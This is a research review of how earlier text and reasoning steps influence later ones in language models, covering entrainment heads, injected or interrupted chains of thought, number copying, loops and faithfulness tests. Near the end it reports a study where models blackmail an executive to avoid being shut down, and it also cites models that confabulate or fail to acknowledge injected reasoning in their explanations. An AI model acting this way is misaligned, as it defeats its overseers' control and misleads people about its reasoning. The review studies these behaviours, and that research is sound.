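Niu and colleagues looked for the heads responsible for contextual entrainment among the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each head a switch that multiplies its output by 1 or 0, and trained all the switches together instead of testing heads one at a time. Training can't adjust an on-off switch gradually, so they controlled each switch with an underlying number that could change smoothly. They trained the switches to lower the context word's logit relative to the right answer's while turning off few heads.

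For questions about capital cities, they found 36 such heads, or 3.5%. Across 15 kinds of fact, the number ranged from 30 to 110, or roughly 3% to 11%. The next table gives their results for capital cities. The context is a statement about another country's capital, and the context word is the city it names.

| | Heads on, no context | Heads on, with context | Heads off, no context | Heads off, with context |
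|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the right answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the context word | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Average rank of the context word | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

The context raised its own word's logit by 4.24 with the heads on and by 0.14 with them off, so turning them off removed about 97% of the entrainment.

The first row is more relevant to leakage. The right answer doesn't appear in the context, but the context raised its logit by 1.17 with the heads on and by 1.72 with them off. Removing most of the copying therefore didn't remove the context's influence on other words. This influence is probably legitimate, as in the earlier example about the language of Argentina. The training also favoured the right answer directly, which may explain why the effect grew.

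Niu and colleagues describe the damage to the model's other abilities as small. Average accuracy on ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 56.3% to 55.5%. The averages for the other kinds of fact also changed little, but some individual results changed a lot. The accuracy of the model's first-choice answers fell from 72% to 54.5% for the country a landmark is in, and rose from 37% to 60.3% for the language of a country. Niu and colleagues consider this measure unstable because some questions have several acceptable answers. That objection is fair for the colour of an apple, but less so for the location of a landmark. Even when they accepted a right answer anywhere in the model's top ten, accuracy on which continent a landmark is on fell from 97% to 83%.

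The method also doesn't find a unique set of heads. Five more runs on capital cities selected between 60 and 96 heads each. For any two runs, the heads found by both made up 32% to 55% of the heads found by either. Chance would give about 3% to 5%, so the selection is far from random, but other heads may be able to take over when some are turned off.

Liu and Chu applied a similar method to whole sentences in six models. The switches minimised

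loss = softplus(L_c − L_r) + α KL(P ‖ P_m) + λ (average probability that a head is off)

L_c is the average log-probability of the context sentence, and L_r is that of the response the model would give without context. Both are measured with the context in the prompt. Softplus(x) is log(1 + eˣ), so the first term is small once L_r is well above L_c. The second term grows as the original model's predictions without context (P) and those of the switched model (P_m) diverge. The constants α and λ set the weight of the last two terms.

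Liu and Chu trained a separate set of switches for each of 16 kinds of fact. They called a head "shared" if at least 8 of the 16 sets switched it off. These shared heads made up 2% to 4% of each model's heads. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives averages over the six models, with accuracy in percentage points.

| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
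|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5 | 60.7 |
| Random | 2.01 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| Specific to each kind of fact | 0.05 | −6.8 | +1.4 |
| Shared | 1.11 | −2.3 | +3.8 |

The random control shows that removing an arbitrary 2% to 4% of heads does not reduce entrainment. Removing the shared heads is a better compromise than removing the specific ones, but it eliminates only about half the entrainment. It also lowered accuracy without context by 8.7 points in the base version of Gemma 2, but by very little in the instruction-tuned models.

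Entrainment heads and token induction heads may overlap, especially in Liu and Chu's study, because repeating a whole sentence gives an induction head plenty of cues. Comparing the two lists of heads in one model would show whether they do.

### From carried meaning to leakage

The two-route study shows that a model can carry a meaning from one place to another without the exact words. In translation, the prompt asks the model to output the same concept it was given. Leakage also requires carrying a meaning forward, but the model then produces a different concept that nobody requested, as when "beekeeper" leads to "honey" in the invented trace. Concept heads might carry "beekeeper" forward, and later layers might then produce "honey". Other heads might also be responsible.

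Holtzman and West suggest that leakage occurs because attention gives a model such precise access to earlier text. As behavioural evidence, they cite their decoy experiment, in which a second word partly or wholly replaced the secret as the story's theme. But any influence of earlier text must pass through some attention heads, and we need to know which ones. Holtzman and West acknowledge that studying the model's internals might clarify the mechanism. Ramnauth and Scassellati compared how strongly individual heads attended to a banned concept under different instructions. However, how strongly a head attends to a word doesn't show how the head affects the output.

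A direct test would switch off the concept heads and measure leakage on the gender prompts from Chen and colleagues. In Llama 3.1 8B, mentioning that someone walked past a stereotyped place or thing shifted the log-odds of "She" against "He" by 0.73 toward the stereotype. These prompts suit the test because they don't contain the pronouns, so repetition can't explain the shift, and because nobody has to judge a text to measure it. We would measure the shift again with the top concept heads off, and separately with the same number of token heads or random heads off. If concept heads cause the leakage, the shift should shrink much more with them off than with the token or random heads off.

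There seems to be no published study, as of October 2026, that has done this.

Switching off heads also changes what a model does without the concept, so the result would need careful interpretation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that removing most heads other than induction heads appeared to improve in-context learning, because the models had become worse at ordinary prediction and the context could help them more. A leakage score could rise or fall for the same reason, so we would have to report the results with and without the concept separately, as well as the difference.

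We could also reverse the test by inserting the concept heads' outputs from a prompt about a beekeeper into one about a plumber. If the model then mentioned honey more often, those heads would be enough to bring the theme into the output. The same approach would work on a reasoning trace that mentions the beekeeper in an early step.

Even a clear positive result might not offer a way to prevent leakage. Translation and synonyms depend on concept heads, so switching off those heads could remove the honey but also leave the model unable to use the meaning of earlier text when a task requires it.

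## Does an unrelated reasoning step change the steps that follow?

An unrelated reasoning step can change what follows, sometimes so much that the model solves the wrong problem. But the evidence for this comes from steps that researchers wrote into traces. We don't know whether themes leak between steps that a model writes itself, because no published study seems to have applied a leakage measure such as Leak-Rate to successive steps of an unaltered trace. The closest experiments measure wrong answers, copied numbers or extra text, all of which can change without any leakage.

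### What natural traces show so far

Finding leakage in natural traces would require both Bogdan and colleagues' influence scores and a record of which steps depend on which. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides something close to such a record. Its dataset contains about 248,000 steps in 1,260 traces from five models working on competition mathematics, science questions and debating topics. It labels the links between steps with 14 categories, such as inferring a result from a premise, restating an earlier step, or giving an example of a general idea. Four of the researchers first labelled 31 other traces by hand and agreed closely, and then Google's Gemini models labelled the 1,260.

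In the invented trace, the sum with the honey jars would be linked to the claim about odd numbers as an example, but not to the beekeeper's wages. None of the 14 link categories covers a shared theme, so leakage would appear in this dataset as influence between two steps with no link. Many pairs of steps have no link, because a step has on average 1.3 to 2.0 links to earlier steps, while the mathematics traces of one model, QwQ-32B, averaged 456 steps.

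A missing link between two steps doesn't prove that they are independent, because the later step may depend on the earlier one through a third step. The automatic labels also contain mistakes. On the hand-labelled traces, the links had an F1 score of 0.65, where 1 means that the labeller found every link and added no wrong ones.

Lee and colleagues also compared the links with scores from Bogdan and colleagues' attention-blocking method, using QwQ-32B's mathematics traces. The scores predicted the links better than chance, but not significantly better than picking the nearest earlier steps. One possible reason is that a model draws on whatever it wrote recently, whether or not the next step requires it, which would leave a lot of room for leakage. Another plausible reason is that the scores are too noisy to pick out the links, given how poorly Bogdan and colleagues' own two methods agreed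 with each other.

### Reasoning from the wrong question

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, gave a model a question to solve but put reasoning about a different question into its trace. They did this by prefilling, which means writing the start of a trace and letting the model continue it. They left the trace open so the model could notice the problem and start again. They had considered studying mistakes in traces that models write unaided, which they grant would be closer to everyday use, but they thought such mistakes would be hard to detect or even define.

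They call the inserted passages "thoughts" and use four types. The examples in the table are for a question that gives some values of a degree-5 polynomial p(x) and asks for p(8), which is 3/56.

| Type of thought | Where it came from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 15 handwritten passages of filler | The passage promises to go step by step and announces an answer without giving one |
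| Irrelevant | 1,590 passages of models' reasoning about other questions | A solution to a question about photosynthesis |
| Misdirecting | Models' reasoning about a slightly altered question | A search for p(6) of a polynomial of degree 3 |
| Incorrect | A small model's failed attempts at the same question | A solution that arrives at 1/9 |

The 2,064 questions came from five test sets: AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems), ARC Challenge (1,172 science questions), GPQA Diamond (198 harder science questions) and HumanEval (164 programming tasks). Only 1,240 of them were usable for the incorrect thoughts, because the small model had to fail a question at least once in five attempts.

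Most of the tests used five R1-Distill models, which are smaller models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, with 7, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. Without an inserted thought, each averaged above 70% accuracy across the five sets. Every type of thought lowered accuracy, and the irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting ones lowered it the most. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original value, which would take a model from 75% to 6%.

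The models could usually identify an irrelevant thought when asked. When given a question and a thought, the large models almost always judged correctly whether the thought solved that question or a different one. They struggled when the same text appeared at the start of their own reasoning trace.

Larger models did worse than smaller ones when the irrelevant thought was short. Yang and colleagues cut the thoughts to 10%, 33% and 66% of their length. At 10%, the smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, even though larger models did better without an inserted thought. In two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, larger models also did no better and often did worse. The trend was weaker at 33% and 66%, and model size made little difference at full length.

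They then read 30 successes and 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model after it had received a 10% irrelevant thought. In 16 of the successes, the model noticed in its trace that it was working on the wrong question. In 9, it recovered only in the reply after the trace, and in 5 it got the right answer by luck. In 28 of the failures, it continued the inserted thought. In 29 of the failures, the model stopped to reconsider at least once, but only to check its work on the wrong problem.

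Hints to reconsider helped a little. Adding an instruction to watch for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points. Ending the inserted thought with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, and by 2 to 13 points for the others. Accuracy with incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts still reached at most about half its normal level.

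### Why this is derailment and not leakage

A model that should find p(8) but instead answers a question about photosynthesis has switched tasks. Its later steps on photosynthesis depend on how the earlier ones set up the question, so by the definition used here there is no leakage between them, even though none of them helps the user. Leakage would occur if, for example, the model returned to the polynomial and solved it correctly, but described a growing term as a plant reaching for the light.

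Measuring accuracy can't reveal that kind of leak, since the answer would still be 3/56. Even errors in a trace often don't change the answer. Lee and colleagues found that only 14% of the erroneous steps in reasoning models' traces led to a wrong final answer, mostly because the models never used the other erroneous steps to reach their answers.

The results may also overstate how easily a model is distracted by its own writing. A model given a polynomial problem would hardly ever begin by writing that it has a question about photosynthesis. The inserted passage replaces the opening in which the model would normally go over the problem, so the trace may not mention the polynomial at all. The passage also contradicts the prompt about what the task is, and training to continue text could lead a model to follow the more recent of two conflicting questions.

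The comparison with leakage is loose because a passing theme, such as a beekeeper in a worked example, makes no claim about the task. It should disrupt later steps less than a whole wrong problem would. But it is also harder to detect, and a model that did detect it would have no error to correct.

### Interrupting a trace that has already started

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) call Yang and colleagues' set-up less realistic, and closer to an attack through the prompt, because it uses none of the model's own reasoning. They instead had each of nine open models write a solution, then altered the trace at a point about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, deleted the rest and had the model continue.

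Two of their seven alterations replaced the current step with text irrelevant to the problem, one with a random paragraph from Wikipedia and the other with the opening of a reasoning trace on an unrelated topic. The model continued eight times from each altered trace, and the researchers counted the model as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer. They used 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems.

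The models nearly always recovered. In one example, a paragraph about slavery was inserted into the trace of a 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model as it worked on a problem about a two-digit number. The model wrote that the paragraph had nothing to do with the problem and resumed solving it. When the inserted text was about bias in machine learning, the model first added an example about facial recognition, and only then wrote that it had gone "a bit off track".

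A likely reason for the difference from Yang and colleagues' results is that the model's own earlier steps keep the right question in the trace. The problems were also easier for the models, because von Recum and colleagues kept only those that all nine had already solved. The unrelated text was probably shorter too. Their printed example of an unrelated opening is a single sentence, while Yang and colleagues' shortest irrelevant thoughts were a tenth of a full passage of reasoning. Newer models don't explain the difference, since both studies tested several of the same R1-Distill models and all nine models date from 2025.

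The two studies' results also seem to conflict on model size, because von Recum and colleagues found larger models more robust. But the weakest model they tested had 1.5 billion parameters, fewer than any model Yang and colleagues tested, and their other models performed similarly to one another.

Recovery was less reliable on the logic problems. When the interruption came 10% of the way in, adding the word "Wait" after an unrelated opening raised the share of robust cases by 20.5 percentage points, averaged over the nine models. Without that word, the models must have failed on at least a fifth of these cases. The gain was about 7 points when the interruption came near the end, which fits the idea that an interruption disrupts a model less once it has done more of its own reasoning.

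Models also wrote more text to recover. Unrelated openings lengthened the traces by 21% to 441%, depending on the model, with a median of 35%. Wikipedia paragraphs lengthened them by 53% to 665%, with a median of 158%. The 441% increase came from Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, whose traces also grew by 404% after another model had added a correct step, so most of its extra length had little to do with the opening being unrelated.

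A longer trace shows that the interruption made the reasoning less efficient, but not that any of its meaning carried over. Von Recum and colleagues measured how often the models expressed doubt afterwards. Doubt rose sharply and returned to normal within about five sentences, so the models seem to have recovered from the interruption quickly. The unrelated topic could still influence later steps after the doubt has faded. We could test this by checking whether the later steps stay closer in meaning to that topic than the corresponding steps of the original trace are.

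Earlier reasoning can also disrupt a later step without any of its content appearing there. *RecaLLM* (2026) describes models that solve a mathematics problem correctly but then often fail to reproduce a value from a dictionary in their context, even when the researchers take them to the exact point in the trace where the lookup starts. The paper calls this being "lost in thought". If we found that unrelated steps made a model worse at a later task, we would have to rule out this sort of interference before attributing the decline to leakage.

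### Style carries over

Another of von Recum and colleagues' alterations had a longer-lasting effect. They used a language model to paraphrase the trace up to the chosen point, which kept the content but removed much of the hedging. The reasoning model then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt 7.6% of the time, compared with 15.3% in unaltered traces. Seven of the nine models also wrote traces that were 22% to 62% shorter, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other alteration.

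This is good evidence that an incidental feature of earlier steps can shape later steps in the same trace. But the feature is style, and the meaning of the earlier steps stayed the same, so the effect isn't semantic leakage.

Even a single opening word can change the steps that follow. According to *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), beginning a trace with "Okay" or "Alright" makes models backtrack and verify more, which leads to longer responses and better results in mathematics. Neither word has a subject that could leak into later steps. An experiment that swaps one earlier step for another should therefore keep the wording and tone as similar as possible. Otherwise, researchers may mistake an effect of style for an effect of meaning.

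*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) studies how models interpret words such as "some", which people often take to mean "some but not all". Reasoning tends to push models toward the literal reading. To counter this, the researchers began the trace with a fixed sentence about what the speaker intends to convey. As controls, they used two other sentences of the same length (26 tokens), one asking for careful step-by-step reasoning and the other for a check of what the words strictly entail. The sentence about intent restored more of the everyday reading than either control did, so its content mattered, not just the presence of an extra sentence.

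What a speaker means is relevant to interpreting "some", so using it is legitimate. The same design with irrelevant opening sentences, such as one about a beekeeper and one about a plumber, would come close to testing for leakage.

We can't rely on asking a model whether an earlier step influenced it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, and the hints changed the outputs. When the researchers asked the models to explain the change, the models failed to acknowledge the inserted reasoning in over 90% of the cases with the most extreme hints, and gave unrelated explanations instead. Those hints were meant to change the answer. A model is even less likely to report the influence of an incidental association, such as when a mention of a beekeeper leads it to write about honey.

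### Copying the last number

Steps can also affect the final answer through copying. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) studied three small models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The models wrote their steps, then a marker, then the answer, which was the last number in the steps in 96% to 97% of cases.

That alone isn't surprising, since a model that works out the answer correctly would also write it last. Liu argues that the wrong answers are more revealing, because they matched the last number 90.5% to 95.7% of the time. But a model would produce the same pattern if it made a mistake in its working, wrote down the wrong result and then reported it.

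The stronger evidence comes from altered traces. Liu took problems that each model had solved, changed the numbers in the working, prefilled the altered working and had the model write only the final answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The set of problems varies slightly between rows.

| Working supplied to the model | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
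| None | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| All numbers wrong | 7.9 | 11.7 | 3.7 |
| Steps right, final answer wrong | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Steps right, cut off before the answer | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Steps wrong, final answer right | 100 | 99.1 | 58.0 |
| Unchanged | 100 | 99.6 | 60.4 |

Gemma's scores are low throughout because it handles prefilled working poorly. For Qwen and Llama, whether the earlier steps were right made almost no difference as long as the answer itself was there. When the steps were right but the final number was wrong, both models gave that wrong number more than 90% of the time. When Liu removed the final number, Qwen got 39.9% right, so it could sometimes finish the calculation but usually copied the final number when there was one.

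This helps explain the older finding that shuffling the steps of a worked solution does little harm. The number the model needs is still in the text. When Liu kept the answer step at the end and shuffled only the others, Qwen regained 99% of the accuracy it had lost through full shuffling, and Llama regained 93%. Shuffling did far more damage on logic puzzles with letters for answers. Those puzzles differ from arithmetic in other ways too, so this difference supports the explanation without proving it.

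The wording around the wrong number mattered as well as its position. When the words "the answer is" introduced the number, Qwen and Llama copied it 89% and 88% of the time, respectively. They copied a bare number 45% and 26% of the time, and a number introduced by "Note:" 21% and 34% of the time. The models were responding to a statement that looked like a conclusion. It's arguably legitimate for the answer line to rely on such a statement, and the fault lies in not checking it.

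Larger models copied wrong numbers less often. When Liu put a wrong number after the correct answer, the smallest Qwen and Llama models copied it 87% to 95% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model copied it 9.5% of the time. Training for reasoning may also help, but a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model still copied the wrong number 71% of the time.

Switching off attention heads gave further evidence of copying. Llama's accuracy fell from 99% to 79% with five selected heads off, while switching off five random heads had no effect. The heads involved overlapped with the induction heads more than chance would predict in Llama and Gemma, but not in Qwen.

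A copied number counts here as verbatim repetition. Liu's experiments concern how a model gets from finished steps to an answer, not how one step affects the next. But they show a problem with judging a step's influence by the final answer. If a small model just copies the last number, changing an earlier step may not change the answer, even if the same change would have altered every later step had the model written those steps itself.

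### Additions written as sentences

de Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, examined whether the meaning of words can interfere with a calculation that doesn't depend on it. They gave models a table that replaced each digit and sign with a word or string of letters, and then an addition written in the new symbols. With one of these tables, 34825 + 6071 = becomes "what is the capital of France, answer in one word". The right response is 40,896, and a model that responds "Paris" has answered the sentence instead.

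There were four levels of meaning, the last of which had two versions:

- **Level 1:** meaningless strings of letters.
- **Level 2:** random words that make no sense together.
- **Level 3:** words that form an ordinary statement, such as one about a cat jumping over a fence.
- **Level 4a:** a request that calls for a long reply, such as a poem about bears.
- **Level 4b:** a question with a short answer, such as the capital of France.

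Each level had five additions, and each model attempted each one ten times. The table shows the percentage of attempts that didn't produce the right sum.

| Level | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 4a | 40 | 0 | 6 | 40 |
| 4b | 60 | 6 | 12 | 60 |

GPT-4o and r1 have the same error rate at four of the five levels. With 50 attempts per cell, this could be an odd coincidence, or one model's figures may be a copying error in the paper.

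If the figures are right, errors rise steeply once the words form a request. The evidence that meaning has an effect without a request is weaker. GPT-4o made 3 errors in 50 attempts with meaningless letters and 9 with ordinary statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The symbols also differ in ways other than meaning. Some level 3 and 4 sentences use a full stop, comma or question mark as a symbol, which de Leeuw and colleagues acknowledge may not be equivalent to words.

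Few of the errors show that the meaning of the sentence influenced the output. The models answered the sentence in only 10 of the 1,000 attempts. In most of the rest, they tried the addition and got it wrong, which looks more like interference than leakage. Even "Paris" is doubtful evidence of leakage, because the prompt contains the question and a model that answers it has followed the wrong instruction.

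### Does written reasoning amplify misleading associations?

De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that an unrelated reasoning step may change the steps that follow. They propose that a model repeats parts of the sentence in its trace, which draws more attention to those words and makes it harder to treat them as digits. As evidence, they note that the only models that ever answered the sentence were o1 and r1, the two trained to reason first, and that r1 made more mistakes than v3.

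The other comparison between models suggests the opposite. At level 4b, o1 made errors in 6% of attempts and GPT-4o in 60%. De Leeuw and colleagues also note that v3 writes out its steps in its answers, so it isn't a good example of a model without written reasoning. This means o1, r1 and v3 all reasoned in writing, and two of them were the most accurate models in the study. GPT-4o, the model least inclined to reason in writing, had the highest error rate or tied for the highest at every level.

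There are also few cases in which reasoning models answered the sentence, 3 from o1 and 7 from r1. Each prompt ran ten times, so one or two sentences could account for most of these cases. The models also differ in their training, so even a clear gap between r1 and v3 wouldn't show that the trace caused it.

The experiment varied the meaning in the prompt but not in any earlier reasoning step, so it can't show whether the trace added to the prompt's influence. The researchers couldn't examine o1's traces because OpenAI doesn't reveal them. But r1's traces are open, so the researchers could have checked whether r1 failed more often when it repeated more of the sentence.

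*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) shows more directly how a trace can build on a misleading concept. In one example, the user asked a 7-billion-parameter R1 model for a haiku about a quark, while the researchers planted the concept "antibiotic" in the model. Even after a warning about the true topic, the model wrote in its trace that the user had first asked about a quark and then switched to antibiotics. It wrote the haiku about antibiotics. The invented story varied between runs but always ended with the planted topic.

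The authors call reasoning "an amplifier" because the model turns a small planted concept into hundreds of tokens of text, including a justification for it. The example shows that a trace can elaborate on a concept the user never mentioned, but to establish amplification, we would need to know that the same planted concept has less effect on the answer when the model doesn't write a trace. Because the researchers planted the concept and it concerned what the user wanted, it also influenced the output much more than a stray theme in an earlier step would have.

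## Which experiments can separate leakage, repetition and legitimate use?

An experiment can separate leakage, repetition and legitimate use only if it changes the meaning and the wording of an early step independently, in a task where the later step doesn't need the early one. No published study seems to have done this with reasoning traces, but most of the necessary methods exist. Researchers can count repeated wording, compare steps by meaning, and rewrite or remove a step to see what changes. The studies below used reasoning traces, but they tested for repetition or effects on the answer rather than leakage.

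### Counting shared words

The simplest measure of repetition uses n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. The overlap between a later step and an earlier one is

overlap = (n-grams in the later step that also occur in the earlier one) / (all n-grams in the later step)

The invented trace begins with "Say she is a beekeeper; 30 hours at $14 an hour gives her $420 for the week." The step that copies its calculation has 12 words, which form 10 three-word sequences. All 10 occur in the original, so the overlap is 100%. The reworded version ("So thirty hours' work, paid at fourteen dollars each, earns the beekeeper 420 dollars") has 14 words and 0% overlap, because none of its 12 three-word sequences occurs in the original. The table gives the counts for all four later steps, ignoring punctuation and dollar signs.

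| The later step | Single words shared | Three-word sequences shared |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate use ($1,680 for four weeks) | 4 of 9 | 0 of 7 |
| Verbatim repetition | 12 of 12 | 10 of 10 |
| Restatement | 5 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Semantic leakage (jars of honey) | 1 of 15 | 0 of 13 |

The three-word sequences identify the copy but don't distinguish the other three from each other. Single words don't help much either, and the honey example shares only the word "an" with the first step.

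*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) applies the same idea to a whole trace, measuring the proportion of five-word sequences that are repeated and the variety of the vocabulary. As mathematics problems get harder, DeepSeek-R1 repeats more sequences and uses a less varied vocabulary. These measures are useful for finding a model that keeps repeating itself, but they don't show whether any theme has spread.

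### Comparing steps by meaning

Embedding similarity can find a restatement that shares no three-word sequence with the original. But similarity between two steps doesn't show that the earlier one influenced the later one, because both may reflect the same question. If a user asks about a honey harvest, steps 4 and 40 will probably both mention honey, and step 40 would do so even if the model had never written step 4.

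One way to allow for this is to compare step 4 with late steps from other traces that answer the same question. Suppose the average similarity is 0.83 within a trace and 0.81 between traces (invented figures). The question and the model's usual way of answering it could account for the 0.81, leaving only 0.02 specific to the trace. Even that 0.02 might come from a plan in step 2 that shaped both later steps.

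The threshold for calling two steps "the same" also matters. To check whether a later sentence recurs in a new continuation, Bogdan and colleagues find its closest match and accept any similarity above 0.8. That is only the median similarity in their data, so a continuation with dozens of sentences will often contain a match by chance. A loose threshold makes some sense for recognising the same mathematical move in different words, but it would be a bad choice for detecting leakage, because "7 jars of honey" and "7 jars of paint" would probably count as the same sentence.

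### Asking a judge which steps are redundant

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoTJudger*, used GPT-5 to find redundant steps in traces from 21 reasoning models. GPT-5 divides a trace into steps and labels what each one does, such as drawing an inference, checking a result or repeating something. Steps that repeat the same content get the same identifier. The method then links the steps in a graph and lists the routes from the problem to a correct answer, starting with the shortest. GPT-5 reads each route in turn and decides whether its steps are enough to derive the answer. The first route that passes is the "shortest effective path". If a trace has V steps and L of them are on this path, its redundancy ratio is

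R = (V − L) / V

A 50-step trace with a 10-step path would have a ratio of 80%. On 896 questions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, the average ratio ranged from 33% for Gemini 3 Pro to 87% for Qwen3-Max. Repetition and clarification made up 10–20% of the steps in every subject.

To test the method, Li and colleagues ran it three times on 2,688 traces, and the results were 94% consistent. They also had GPT-5 rewrite each path with the final answer hidden, then gave the rewritten path to the model that had produced the trace. That model gave the same answer as before 95% of the time. The first test shows that the judge is stable, but its judgments could still be wrong. The second test is more informative, but a model that has solved a question once can often solve it again, so we would need to know how often it gives the same answer without the path.

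A redundancy judge would also fail to flag the honey jars. The user asked for an example with odd numbers, and the step with the honey jars supplies one, so the step belongs on the shortest path even though the task doesn't require honey. To help detect leakage, a judge would have to decide which details within a step the task calls for. A pointless third check of the beekeeper's wages, on the other hand, is redundant but isn't leakage.

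### Loops

Repetition is most extreme when a reasoning model loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if any 30-gram appears in it at least 20 times. The researchers tested open reasoning models on problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, sampling 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. At low temperature, the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill Qwen model looped in 76% of its responses and the 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped in 30%, while its teacher model, QwQ-32B, looped in only 4%.

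Pipis and colleagues explain part of this with a simple calculation. Suppose that at some point in the training traces, the writer makes progress 70% of the time and goes back to an earlier point 30% of the time. The right way forward varies between five options, and the model can't tell which one applies, so it can do no better than give each option 0.7 / 5, or 14%. Going back keeps its 30% and is the most likely move, so at a temperature of 0 the model always goes back. Small transformers that the researchers trained on a path-finding puzzle with these proportions did loop at low temperature.

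One possible reason for repetition is unrelated to the subject of the earlier text: the model goes back because it can't work out the next step. In one case, researchers cut off a trace by the smallest OpenThinker3 model just before its final loop and had QwQ-32B continue it. QwQ-32B made progress without looping, so the earlier text alone wasn't enough to cause the loop.

Loops can also begin before any wording repeats. In the same trace, the small model first derived one fact repeatedly, then later repeated a single statement endlessly. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) report this order as a general pattern in *Circular Reasoning*. They sorted the sentences of looping traces into 200 clusters by the model's internal states. Sentences with different wording were already falling into the same few clusters in turn before the exact repetition started. An n-gram count would therefore miss the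 start of such a loop.

Duan and colleagues also found that loops of whole statements are mostly a problem of reasoning models. On 700 tasks that they designed to provoke loops, the rate was as high as 45% for one reasoning model but below 3% for every base and instruction-tuned model. (On AIME 2025, it never exceeded 7%.)

Restating a fact in new words is not leakage. Loops could badly distort a measure of leakage. If a trace mentions honey and then repeats that sentence 200 times, the repetitions shouldn't count as 200 signs of leakage. Discarding looping traces could also bias the results, because the concept being tested might affect how often the model loops. It would be safer to score each trace once and report how often the model loops for each version of the early step.

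### From cutting a trace short to resampling it

None of the measures so far shows that one step caused anything in another. To show that, we have to change a step. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several tests of this kind to find out whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes. The tests used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks, and the traces averaged only four sentences.

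- **Truncation:** They cut a trace short after each sentence and asked for the answer straight away. On three tasks, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it did so more than 60% of the time.
- **Inserted errors:** They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. The answers changed most on AQuA and on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, which were also the two tasks most affected by truncation.
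- **Paraphrase:** They reworded the beginning of a trace and let the model continue. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task.

Later studies showed that truncation can be misleading because it doesn't let the model finish. In one of Bogdan and colleagues' examples, the question is how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first heads toward 20, since each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model starts converting the number to decimal, which eventually leads it to 19. When the researchers let the model continue from each point 100 times, accuracy rose sharply at sentence 13. Forcing an immediate answer hid this rise because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

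*Reasoning that Travels* supports the same point with traces that one model wrote and another read. On AIME problems, when the second model had to answer immediately, 94.5% of its first correct answers came only once the trace had stated the answer. When it could continue reasoning, 88% came before the trace stated the answer. So on problems like these, truncation mostly measures when the answer appears in the text.

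A sentence written by a researcher may also affect the model's reasoning differently from one the model generates. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) tested this in a scenario where a model handling a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers tried to prevent this by adding a sentence to the reasoning trace, such as one expressing doubt. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other traces barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model generated at that point in the trace changed the rate much more, and in some cases reduced it to zero. About a quarter of the sentences from outside the trace had no visible effect on the text right after them, compared with 11% of those the model generated at that point.

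Resampling also allows a fair comparison, because the model continues from the same text every time and only chance decides which sentence it writes next. The groups of traces then differ in that sentence and in whatever follows from it. The sentences may still differ in more than the feature being studied. For example, a sentence expressing doubt may also be shorter or more polite than the others.

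### Deleting a step and blocking attention to it

Deleting a single step is often a poor test of whether a later step needs it, because a model can often do without any one step. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or altering one step while leaving the rest of the trace alone gave no informative result. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since the model could recover the answer from other steps. Deleting many steps at once is more informative. *ATTNPO* (2026) ranks steps by how strongly certain attention heads focus on them while the model writes its solution. Removing the bottom 30% made little difference, while removing the top 30% reduced the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

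The model may also write the deleted content again. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until a sentence's content stayed out of the rest of the trace, and counted the rounds this took. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no effect on blackmail. Statements of a plan were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect.

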